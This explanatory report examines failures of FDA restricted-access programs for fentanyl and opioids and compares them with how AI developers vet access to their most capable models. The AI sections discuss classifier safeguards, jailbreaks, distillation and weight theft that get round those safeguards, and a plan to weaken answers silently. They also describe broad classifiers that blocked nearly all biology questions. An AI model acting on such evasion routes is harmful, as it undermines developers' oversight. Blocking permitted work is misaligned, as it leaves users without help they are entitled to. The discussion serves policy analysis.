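The FDA's program for fast-acting fentanyl certified prescribers and pharmacies and enrolled patients, much as the sodium oxybate program did. Yet in its fourth year, according to the manufacturers' own figures, any dose could be fatal for about half of the patients receiving the drugs. The program for other opioids offered doctors optional training, and after five years the FDA still could not tell whether the program had reduced overdoses.

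### The rules for fast-acting fentanyl

Fentanyl is an opioid 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. Its fast-acting forms are lozenges, tablets, films and sprays absorbed through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them for breakthrough pain, the sudden flares that some cancer patients suffer even while taking other opioids around the clock. Those patients have become tolerant of opioids, and a person who hasn't may stop breathing after taking one of these products. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers*, a patient counts as tolerant after at least a week on a daily dose equivalent to 60 milligrams of oral morphine.

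The program began in March 2012 and covered every product of this kind. Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, describe its rules for patients outside hospital:

- Prescribers had to read the training material, pass a test and sign an enrollment form, and then repeat all this every two years.
- Each pharmacy had to put one pharmacist in charge of training the staff. Its computer had to confirm the enrollment of the prescriber, the pharmacy and the patient before each sale.
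- The patient and the prescriber had to sign a form about the risks.

Doctors and pharmacies could comply with each rule without serving its purpose. A doctor could pass the test and then prescribe fentanyl to anyone. The pharmacy's computer checked enrollment but not whether the patient was already taking other opioids. It also enrolled new patients automatically at their first prescription. The signed form could arrive up to ten working days later, and the patient could fill up to three prescriptions before then.

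The FDA soon weakened the form. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues traced the change in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, using 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. At first the prescriber had to state, "My patient is opioid tolerant." The manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgment. After the first annual report, the FDA replaced the sentence with one in which prescribers said they understood which doses make a patient tolerant. A doctor who knew that a patient was not tolerant could truthfully sign the new version.

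### Did the program change prescribing?

The best before-and-after evidence comes from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, examined 99,601 prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl that Medicare patients filled from 2010 to 2014. They used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a change and measures how far later months depart from it. In simplified form:

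monthly figure = starting level + (old trend × months elapsed) + jump when the program began + (change in trend × months since)

Before the program, an average of 30 percent of first fentanyl prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share fell by about 6 percentage points when the program began, a relative drop of 22.5 percent, and then kept falling by about 2 percent a month.

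Total prescribing of the drugs dropped by 27 percent at first, but about a year later it began to climb, and it returned nearly to its old level. The number of prescribers stayed down, so each was writing more prescriptions on average. Two-thirds of the patients had no cancer diagnosis in the year they filled the prescription. The initial drop was about the same for patients with and without cancer, so the program discouraged the approved use, in cancer patients, as much as the unapproved ones.

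Rollman and colleagues found much worse results in the manufacturers' reports to the FDA. In the fourth-year report, an analysis of insurance claims classed 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51 percent, as not tolerant. A year later the figure ranged from 34.6 to 55.4 percent, depending on the product. Alexander, one of the researchers, held equity in a consultancy whose clients included plaintiffs in opioid lawsuits, but the percentages came from the manufacturers, who had no reason to exaggerate them.

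The gap between the studies is wider than it looks, because the Medicare share would have been near 10 percent by the end of 2014 if it kept falling at the estimated rate.

Part of the gap probably comes from how each group defined tolerance. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of five periods, from the last 7 days to the last 90. The manufacturers required at least seven continuous days of a sufficient dose immediately before the fentanyl prescription. A patient who took 90 milligrams of morphine a day for two months and then nothing for a month averaged 60 milligrams a day over the 90 days, and so would be tolerant in the Medicare study but not in the manufacturers' analysis. The manufacturers' definition reflects the danger better, because the FDA's definition requires current use.

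The studies also covered different people and years. Fleischman and colleagues looked only at Medicare patients, most of them under 65 and probably disabled, and stopped at the end of 2014. They counted first prescriptions, while the 51 percent figure covers all patients who received the drugs. This last difference can't explain the whole gap, because *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, gives 42 percent for first prescriptions, also from the fourth-year data. Both studies may overstate the problem somewhat, since insurance claims miss opioids that patients bought with cash.

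Both findings can be true. The program probably reduced prescribing to patients without opioid tolerance, but far too much of that prescribing continued for a drug that can kill such patients at any dose.

### What the FDA knew, and when

The FDA received signs of trouble every year. Rollman and colleagues reconstructed the exchange between the agency and the manufacturers:

| Manufacturers' report | What it showed | FDA's response |
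|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 39 percent of surveyed prescribers used the drugs for chronic pain unrelated to cancer | August 2014: asked why they did so, and asked the companies to track prescriptions to patients without tolerance |
| December 2014 | 37 percent did so; the companies had detected no improper prescribing | August 2015: asked for an analysis of insurance claims |
| December 2015 | 51 percent of patients were not tolerant | November 2016: asked for a more detailed analysis and a meeting |
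| December 2016 | 35 to 55 percent were not tolerant, depending on the product | December 2017: concluded that the program was not meeting its overall goal, and asked the companies to validate their method |

The companies' plan for prescribers who broke the rules called for penalties ranging from warnings to removal from the program, and it expressly listed prescribing to a patient without opioid tolerance as a violation. Through the fifth year, the companies reported no such prescriptions and no prescribers removed for writing one, even though their own claims analysis had found thousands of patients who received them. The plan relied on sources such as help-line calls and the program's enrollment database to detect violations, and doctors are unlikely to report their own.

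The FDA had some reason to hesitate to tighten the rules, because nobody had validated the method for identifying tolerant patients and stricter rules could have kept cancer patients from a drug they needed. But the uncertainty was about whether a third or half of the patients were in danger. Either figure was too high, and the FDA could have required proof of tolerance while it worked out which was right.

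Nobody knows how many people died as a result. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that up to 57 percent of 291 deaths associated with the drugs may have involved off-label use (use for a purpose the FDA has not approved). In most of those deaths, the reason for taking the drug was unknown, and only 3.9 percent were known to be off-label. RAPS's *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program* gives a later FDA count of 569 cases of harm in 2016 and 2017, 549 of them involving a death. Many users had cancer, so a report of a death doesn't establish that fentanyl caused it.

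### Insys and the sale of Subsys

The rebound in Medicare prescribing coincided with a surge in prescriptions for Subsys, an under-the-tongue fentanyl spray made by Insys Therapeutics. Government data presented at the FDA's 2018 public meeting on the program showed prescriptions for Subsys jumping while those for other fentanyl products fell, according to Pink Sheet's *Subsys Makes A Bad Impression On FDA REMS Panel Members*.

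In May 2019 a federal jury convicted Insys's founder and four other executives of racketeering conspiracy. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes the scheme as bribing medical practitioners to prescribe Subsys off-label. Fleischman and colleagues also cite reports that Insys staff helped prescribers and patients through the safety program's requirements. If so, Insys treated the FDA's controls as paperwork to complete before a sale.

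The program's design made this hard to detect. All the manufacturers shared one program and pooled their data, which saved doctors and pharmacists from using a separate system for each product but concealed differences between products. After reviewing the program's fifth year, the FDA was still asking for separate reports on each product. The convictions came from a criminal prosecution, and as of September 2019 the FDA had not found that any manufacturer had violated the program.

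### Proof of tolerance, nine years later

The FDA announced stricter rules in March 2019, approved them in December 2020 and put them into effect in March 2021, more than five years after the fourth-year report. Prescribers now had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription. Before each sale, the pharmacy had to check whether the patient's tolerance had changed, using its own records, a state prescription database or a call to the prescriber. Every outpatient also had to join a registry that tracks overdoses, addiction and other harm.

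These rules required a real check before each supply of the drug, as the better restricted-access programs do. But the new goals were narrower than the old ones, because they no longer said that the drugs should go "only to appropriate patients". The FDA explained that it had meant the program to protect patients without opioid tolerance, not necessarily to stop off-label prescribing, which is generally legal. The HHS Office of Inspector General worried that doctors might take the omission as approval of off-label prescribing.

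There was little time to see whether the new rules worked. The manufacturers stopped making all of these products on September 30, 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them, according to FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines*. The program had 42,164 enrolled patients at the end of 2016, though some had probably stopped treatment. The FDA says it did not ask the companies to stop making the products. The stricter rules, the Insys convictions and the general fall in opioid prescribing may each have contributed to the decline.

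### Voluntary training for other opioids

The FDA's 2012 program for long-acting opioids such as OxyContin covered many more patients and required much less of their doctors. Manufacturers paid independent education providers to run its courses, which no doctor had to take. The program still aimed to reduce addiction, overdose and death from inappropriate prescribing, misuse and abuse while keeping the drugs available to patients in pain.

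Few doctors took the courses. The HHS Office of Inspector General compared the number of prescribers trained with the FDA's targets:

| Annual report | Target | Prescribers trained | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third year | 80,000 | 37,512 | 47 percent |
| Fourth year | 160,000 | 66,881 | 42 percent |
| Fifth year | 192,000 | 88,316 | 46 percent |

After five years, the courses had reached about 28 percent of the roughly 320,000 people who prescribed these drugs. The manufacturers blamed competition from the many other opioid courses that had become available.

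Nobody could show that the training made a difference. Prescriptions and harmful outcomes did fall, but the FDA found that both had been falling before the program began. States were also monitoring prescriptions more closely, and new prescribing standards had appeared. Comparing trained and untrained doctors might have helped a little, although doctors who volunteer for a safety course are probably more careful to begin with. The manufacturers could not make even that comparison because they could not find out who had completed the courses, according to Pink Sheet's *Opioid Continuing Education Rules Hamper REMS Assessments*.

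FDA staff reviewed the program in 2016 and found little evidence that it had changed safety outcomes, but also no proof that it had failed, as Pink Sheet's *Opioid REMS* reports. The evidence was no better by December 2019, when Johns Hopkins University researchers published a study of the FDA's internal documents. They found that the agency had not adequately tracked whether the program worked, according to Mother Jones' *New Internal Documents Paint a Depressing Picture of the FDA’s Response* (2019).

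In 2018 the FDA changed the opioid program's goal from reducing harm to educating doctors, nurses and pharmacists. This made success easier to measure, but a doctor can finish a course and prescribe exactly as before. The FDA also extended the program to immediate-release opioids, which raised the number of products covered from 62 to 347, according to Pink Sheet's *Opioid REMS Increases Nearly Six-Fold As US FDA Adds Immediate-Release Products*.

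### Should the training have been compulsory?

In May 2016 the FDA's outside advisers voted almost unanimously for mandatory training for opioid prescribers, and the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended it again in 2020. The FDA refused both times. It told the inspector general that it supported education for everyone who prescribes opioids, but that a mandate would need a restrictive system like the fentanyl program on a far larger scale, which could make it harder for patients to get pain relief. FDA reviewers had earlier calculated that a mandate would affect at least 320,000 prescribers and 21 million prescriptions, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Opioid REMS Review Puts Brakes On Mandatory Education Push*.

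The fentanyl program gives another reason to doubt that a mandate would have achieved much. Its training was compulsory and ended with a test, and roughly nine in ten surveyed prescribers knew that the drugs were dangerous for patients without opioid tolerance. Many such patients received them anyway. Some doctors disagreed with the restrictions. In the fourth-year survey, 106 of 310 prescribers said they used fast-acting fentanyl for chronic pain unrelated to cancer, mostly because it worked well, it worked fast, or other drugs had failed, and another course would not have addressed those reasons.

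Pink Sheet's *Opioid Prescriber Education Program May Become Mandatory* reports that the FDA later acknowledged that the voluntary program had failed to curb excess prescriptions and overdoses, and planned a workshop on making it mandatory. Congress eventually required training through a different law. Since 2023, anyone applying for or renewing a federal registration to prescribe controlled drugs must have completed at least eight hours of training on addiction, according to FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. The FDA's courses count toward those hours, but its own program still doesn't require anyone to take them.

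### The inspector general's earlier warning

The FDA was warned of these weaknesses well before the fentanyl program's worst results appeared. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013) examined 49 safety programs for many kinds of drugs. The FDA had concluded that 7 were meeting all their goals and 21 were not, and it could not tell for most of the others. Only one of the 19 programs of the strictest kind was meeting all its goals.

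The law also required the FDA to evaluate the restrictions on at least one drug each year, to see whether they kept patients safe without unduly limiting access. By the end of 2011, the FDA had approved 32 programs with such restrictions and evaluated one, the program for isotretinoin. The agency said it had been busy setting up the programs and that they needed time to work before anyone could judge them.

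The inspector general made seven recommendations in 2013, and the FDA agreed with six. It took no firm position on the seventh, which was to ask Congress for the power to enforce its plans for assessing the programs. The FDA accepted two of the four recommendations in the 2020 report, agreeing to use the new fentanyl registry to watch for risky prescribing and to speed up its reviews. It rejected mandatory training and said it would consider seeking a simpler way to fine companies.

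The HHS Office of Inspector General did not close the last two of the 2013 recommendations, on enforcement power and prompt reviews, until March 31, 2025. It closed the 2020 recommendations on reviews and on holding manufacturers accountable the same day, and lists all four as implemented. The two concerning legal power asked only that the FDA seek it, so they could be implemented without Congress granting it. The office had closed the training recommendation in April 2024 as having an "acceptable alternative", probably the new federal training law.

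Most other recent changes concern information and disposal. Since March 2025, pharmacies have been able to order prepaid envelopes for patients to mail back unused opioids. In July 2025 the FDA (2025) ordered new warnings about long-term use on all opioid painkillers, after two observational studies of such use. In March 2026 it updated the outline that the training courses follow.

None of this would show whether the training works, which is getting harder to tell. In the new outline, the FDA (2026) reports that 79,384 Americans died of drug poisoning in 2024. About 10 percent of those deaths involved the class of opioids that includes oxycodone and morphine, while 60 percent involved synthetic opioids, mostly illegal fentanyl. Many of the people in the first group had also taken illegal fentanyl, so even a large improvement in doctors' prescribing might now be hard to see in the national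 death figures.

### The causes of failure

The fentanyl program accepted signed statements when it needed to verify them. It could have done so, because the pharmacies that began checking patients' other prescriptions in 2021 used the kind of records that many pharmacies already held. A signed statement mainly restrains honest people who have misunderstood the rules. It does little to stop a doctor who disagrees with the rules, and nothing to stop one who is taking bribes.

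The companies that sold the drugs also assessed the programs. A consortium of the fentanyl manufacturers ran the surveys and wrote the annual reports, although any finding of improper prescribing implied that its members should sell less. The consortium stopped each survey at about 300 answers, and only 5.8 percent of the prescribers it contacted took part. Careful doctors may have been more likely to reply. Incomplete reporting was common elsewhere too. In the 2013 review, 23 of the 49 company assessments lacked information the FDA had requested. But there is no sign that the fentanyl manufacturers falsified their claims analysis. Once the FDA told them how to do it, they produced the 51 percent figure that showed their program was failing. An outside assessor with access to the same claims could have run that analysis in the first year.

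For years, both programs measured activity and knowledge instead of results. The FDA and the fentanyl manufacturers agreed that understanding was adequate if 65 percent of respondents answered a survey question correctly. They set no threshold for overdoses or for the share of patients without opioid tolerance, so survey scores could be good even while prescribing was dangerous. The opioid program did aim to reduce harm, but it began without any way to separate its own effect from that of other changes happening at the same time. Introducing the courses in some states before others might have provided a comparison.

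Finally, bad results did not trigger action. In the programs the inspector general reviewed in 2013, 19 of 22 deficiencies the FDA had identified in one assessment were still there in the next. Slow reviews made this worse. In July 2016 the FDA told the makers of long-acting opioids that the methods in their third-year report were inadequate. Their fourth-year report was due five weeks later, and they used the same methods. The FDA then held its comments on that report until it had reviewed the fifth, so the companies could not correct the problems until their sixth.

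This last failure probably did the most damage, because prompt action could have repaired the others. The FDA could fine companies that violated a program, but it had not done so in either of these two. It also had no rule for when a program missed its goals without any company breaking a requirement. The fentanyl program could have stated at the start that proof of tolerance would become compulsory if more than, say, 10 percent of patients lacked it. The manufacturers' fourth-year report would then have triggered this requirement, without the two more years the FDA spent on analysis before concluding that the program was failing.

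## Who gets access to the most capable models, and on what terms?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their most capable public models to almost anyone who pays, but they reserve the riskiest capabilities for customers they have vetted. Both companies verify applicants' identities but are much less able to check what applicants will do with their access, so they rely partly on signed promises, as the FDA's fentanyl program did.

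### One model sold as two products

Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same model and cost the same. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic gave access to Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for both versions, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 on subjects the classifiers don't flag. On flagged subjects, it performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers instead, an arrangement Anthropic calls a fallback. The two versions differ greatly in writing exploits, pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a system, because Mythos 5 is far better at this than Opus 4.8.

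For its launch tests, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block hacking requests without rerouting them to Opus, and the model made no progress on the tasks. But the testers did not try to evade the safeguards, so the result applies only to users who don't try to evade them either.

Anthropic's own apps fall back to another model automatically. A business that connects its software directly to Fable 5 gets a refusal and the reason for it, unless its programmers have set up a fallback.

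Anthropic restricts requests about building frontier AI models because rivals might build equally dangerous models with weaker protection, though it also has an obvious commercial reason to slow its rivals. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, the company originally planned to alter some of these requests and limit the model's help without telling the user. After heavy criticism, it switched within 48 hours to a visible fallback. This is also safer, because a user who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may rely on it.

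### Four categories of cybersecurity request

After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
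| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow, though some mistakes will occur |

As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably innocent, mostly in the third category. Some requests in the fourth category are affected too. Anthropic lists taking malware apart to study it as benign, but in its October instructions for security professionals, it warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

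The second category is the hardest to handle with a classifier. Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify who is asking or whether the systems' owner has agreed. This is the main argument for vetting users.

Anthropic's rule on finding software flaws is relative, like the FDA's test for deterrent opioids. It blocks Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but aims to let it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak wouldn't help an attacker today.

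This rule makes sense for a single developer, since a refusal does little good when the attacker can ask another model. But the limit loosens whenever a competitor releases a more capable model, so if every developer follows the same rule, the least cautious one effectively sets the limit for all.

### The cost to biologists

Anthropic reports fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that is an average over all users, and some may encounter them far more often. If 3 percent of sessions concerned biology and the classifier triggered a fallback in all of them, the average could stay below 5 percent while biologists got almost no use from the model.

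Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, as it acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted a narrow filter, partly because Fable 5 was much better at research.

The system card describes an exercise that contributed to this concern. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI models. In 16 hours, each pair used Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better and more feasible plans than any pair with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

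The exercise was small, and every pair used the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate. In a separate trial, five teams used an earlier version of the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the world-class experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but said this judgment was much less clear than for its earlier models.

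Blocking only the dangerous part of biology is difficult because medical research often uses the same knowledge and materials. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks, in which Fable 5 hands a question to a weaker model, fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now explain a patient's lab results or help a doctor with clinical work. It still handed off questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research".

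Anthropic argues that waiting for a precise filter, instead of using a broad one, would have delayed the release of Fable 5 by weeks or months. This is persuasive on fairness to users, because a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 in June was no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing, while programmers gained a much better model. It is less persuasive on safety, because an attacker might get past even a broad filter, which can't happen before the model is released.

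An early release also creates pressure to loosen the filter afterward. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filter's interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic announced at the time that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Interventions can fall because a classifier has become more accurate or because it has become more permissive. Anthropic says it confirmed that the new biology classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it didn't report in its announcement how many the classifier misses.

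### How Anthropic vets its users

Access to Mythos models has widened quickly. About 50 organizations had it in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic added 150 more on June 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Since October, individuals have been able to apply too. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now set three levels of access:

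| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems or bank transfer networks |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also professional credentials or past work | Also authority to test such systems |
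| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Some activities remain off limits at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Anthropic can check some of the evidence well. An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can cite a public accreditation or credit for finding a known flaw. Anthropic prefers sources it can look up itself and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

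Anthropic accepts the organization's word on other conditions. An applicant for Red Team Access attests that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. A company's in-house testers also confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. That approval makes the work legal, but Anthropic's published rules don't require anyone to submit it before each test. In the fentanyl program, the FDA eventually replaced a general statement by doctors with documentation for every prescription. The equivalent here would be to require the system owner's written permission for every job. This would slow down testers, and a criminal could forge the document, but forging one for each target is harder than making one false promise.

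Fast approval limits how much anyone can check about an applicant. In a security researcher's account of an earlier version of the program, published by AppSec Santa (2026), Claude blocked the researcher's work in the morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon. Same-day approval helps honest defenders, who may be responding to an attack in progress, but it leaves time to confirm little more than an applicant's name and perhaps their reputation.

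Even an identity check alone has some value. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the program to the rules that make banks verify customers' identities before opening accounts. A person who has shown a passport knows that investigators can trace an attack to them. That should deter a professional with a career to lose more than a criminal who applies with someone else's documents.

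The program also turns away some real organizations. In an earlier version of the rules, from October, Anthropic said it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access and whether the capabilities "could be diverted". It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Biologists have had to wait longer for access. In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards still on. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, began by inviting selected American organizations, according to R&D World. Anthropic's page for the newest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, invites life scientists to apply. Because the programs are separate, approval to test computer networks doesn't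 give access to help with biological viruses.

Vetted users have access only as long as the developer can supply the model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's security customers lost access along with everyone else when the company suspended both versions in June after a US government order.

### OpenAI's three levels

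OpenAI's program, Daybreak, also has several levels. The public gets the ordinary models with standard safeguards. Vetted individuals and organizations can get Daybreak Blue, which relaxes the safeguards for defensive work. Daybreak Red, for approved organizations, adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

The first two levels differ little. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them, and the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0 percent.

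Blue removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's own refusal training still makes it refuse nearly all of these requests. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model for penetration testers, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that refuses less. Anthropic's approach has the disadvantage that someone who fully jailbreaks Fable 5 gets the abilities of Mythos 5, because the two share an underlying model. Someone who jailbreaks GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't get GPT-5.6-Cyber. The practical difference may be small, since GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits in one of OpenAI's tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best in the standard version of a harder test.

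OpenAI has tightened the terms as its models have improved. Under the current rules in its help center, Blue customers can use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but only Red customers get the same treatment for the more capable GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI announced a specialized model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on November 5, 2026, and even Red customers need separate approval to use it. OpenAI limited it at first to a small number of customers because of concern about misuse, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

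OpenAI vets applicants for Daybreak itself. It may ask an organization about its security work, its intended tasks and other evidence of trustworthiness. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and it says a purchase doesn't guarantee approval. These criteria are vaguer than Anthropic's list of accepted credentials, so it is harder for outsiders to judge how strict the vetting is.

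### Shared, stolen and resold access

A vetted user can pass on access to a model, much as a patient can pass on pills, by lending a login or selling an access key, the code that lets software use the model. OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak or building it into products for outsiders. Customers who want to build such products must join a separate partner program. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the companies allowed to build them.

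Both companies back their rules with technical controls. Individual Daybreak users need a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must come from an approved internet address. Anthropic makes customers replace access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Its system for programmers also counts the users in the two higher levels. If an organization exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes the extra users.

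These controls stop thieves better than they stop dishonest customers. An approved employee can still run a request for a friend and send back the answer, and the login would look normal.

Neither company gives a count in its description of its program, so it is hard to tell how often any of this happens. The sodium oxybate program at least counts suspected diversions. A similar annual count from AI developers would also miss undetected sharing, but it would help show whether wider access is leading to more leaks.

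One way to prevent sharing is to give customers only the result of the model's work, much as patients receive a Sublocade injection but never take the drug home. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes tools that use Mythos 5 to inspect software but return only certain results, such as a flaw or a proposed repair. The customer can't direct the model to carry out an attack or misuse its other skills, but could still misuse a report of an unrepaired flaw.

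Vetting doesn't help when someone takes the model's abilities without becoming a customer of the program. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers, a method called distillation. Someone could also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The stolen copy would run without Fable 5's classifiers, which are separate systems. According to Anthropic's system card, a well-resourced government that tried hard "could have a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected biology skills of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic didn't think such governments were prioritizing an attempt.

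### Holding a model back

A developer can also withhold a model from the public. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and says more than 40 other organizations also got access.

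The purpose was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The maintainers repaired it before Anthropic described it publicly. Anthropic also predicted that other developers would soon have models with similar skills. If so, withholding a model is useful mainly for the repairs defenders make before those models arrive.

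The delay was short. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic announced the expansion and wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it launched Fable 5 and called the new safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* remarks on how quickly Anthropic's position changed. Most likely, Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise and then accepted imprecise ones, which would fit its decision to block nearly all of biology.

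OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. Less than four weeks later it released Astra to the public, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it greatly strengthened its protections before the release. In both cases, the model's dangerous capabilities delayed public sale only until the developer was satisfied with its own safeguards.

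## What can monitoring after release detect?

Drug regulators can count overdoses but often can't tell which product caused them. AI developers have nearly the opposite problem, because they can examine every request to a model they host but rarely learn what the user did with the answer.

Different kinds of organizations also monitor drugs and AI models. In the United States, poison centers, treatment programs, insurers and state death registries gather much of the data on drug abuse. Manufacturers often pay for the studies that use this data, which can take years to produce an answer. An AI developer gathers its own data and can ban an account as soon as it spots a problem, but it also decides how much to tell the public.

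### Where the data on drug abuse come from

No single source covers everyone who abuses a drug, so researchers combine several:

| Source | What it counts | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-center calls | Requests for advice after someone takes a drug | People who never call, including those who die before anyone can help |
| Surveys at treatment centers | The drugs patients say they used, and how they took them | People who avoid treatment, quit on their own or have only begun to experiment |
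| Adverse event reports | Harm that doctors, patients and companies report to the FDA | Harm that nobody reports, and how many people took the drug safely |
| Insurance records linked to deaths | Prescriptions, hospital visits and deaths among insured patients | Pills that came from a friend, a dealer or a cash purchase |
| Online forums | What users write about a drug and how to tamper with it | Users who never post, and whether the posts are true |

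Poison centers and forums can give a warning within days. Death records take much longer, but they measure the outcome that matters most.

Online forums are the best place to see people learning to defeat a drug's abuse deterrent. McNaughton, Coplan and colleagues (2014), in *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions*, searched nearly 6.9 million posts from seven forums about recreational drug use. In the three years after the abuse-deterrent version of OxyContin appeared, they found 37 recipes for getting around the deterrent, 32 of which posters described as workable. Yet only 498 posts reported using one of these recipes to abuse the drug, including 128 that mentioned snorting and 41 that mentioned injecting.

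Purdue employees helped write the paper. The low count is less reassuring than it looks because one clear set of instructions, like a published jailbreak, can serve any number of readers who never post. The posts were also hard to sort. Coders discarded 69 percent of a sample that the search had identified as being about the new tablet, probably in large part because the old and new tablets had the same name.

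### How a falling count can mislead

The number of reports about a drug depends on three things:

reports = people with access × share who abuse it × share of that abuse someone reports

Suppose doctors write a million prescriptions for a tablet in one year and poison centers receive 1,000 calls about its abuse. The manufacturer then introduces a deterrent. Three years later, doctors write 600,000 prescriptions and poison centers receive 600 calls. The company can truthfully say that calls have fallen by 40 percent, but there is still one call for every 1,000 prescriptions. The deterrent has probably done nothing, and calls have fallen only because fewer people have the drug.

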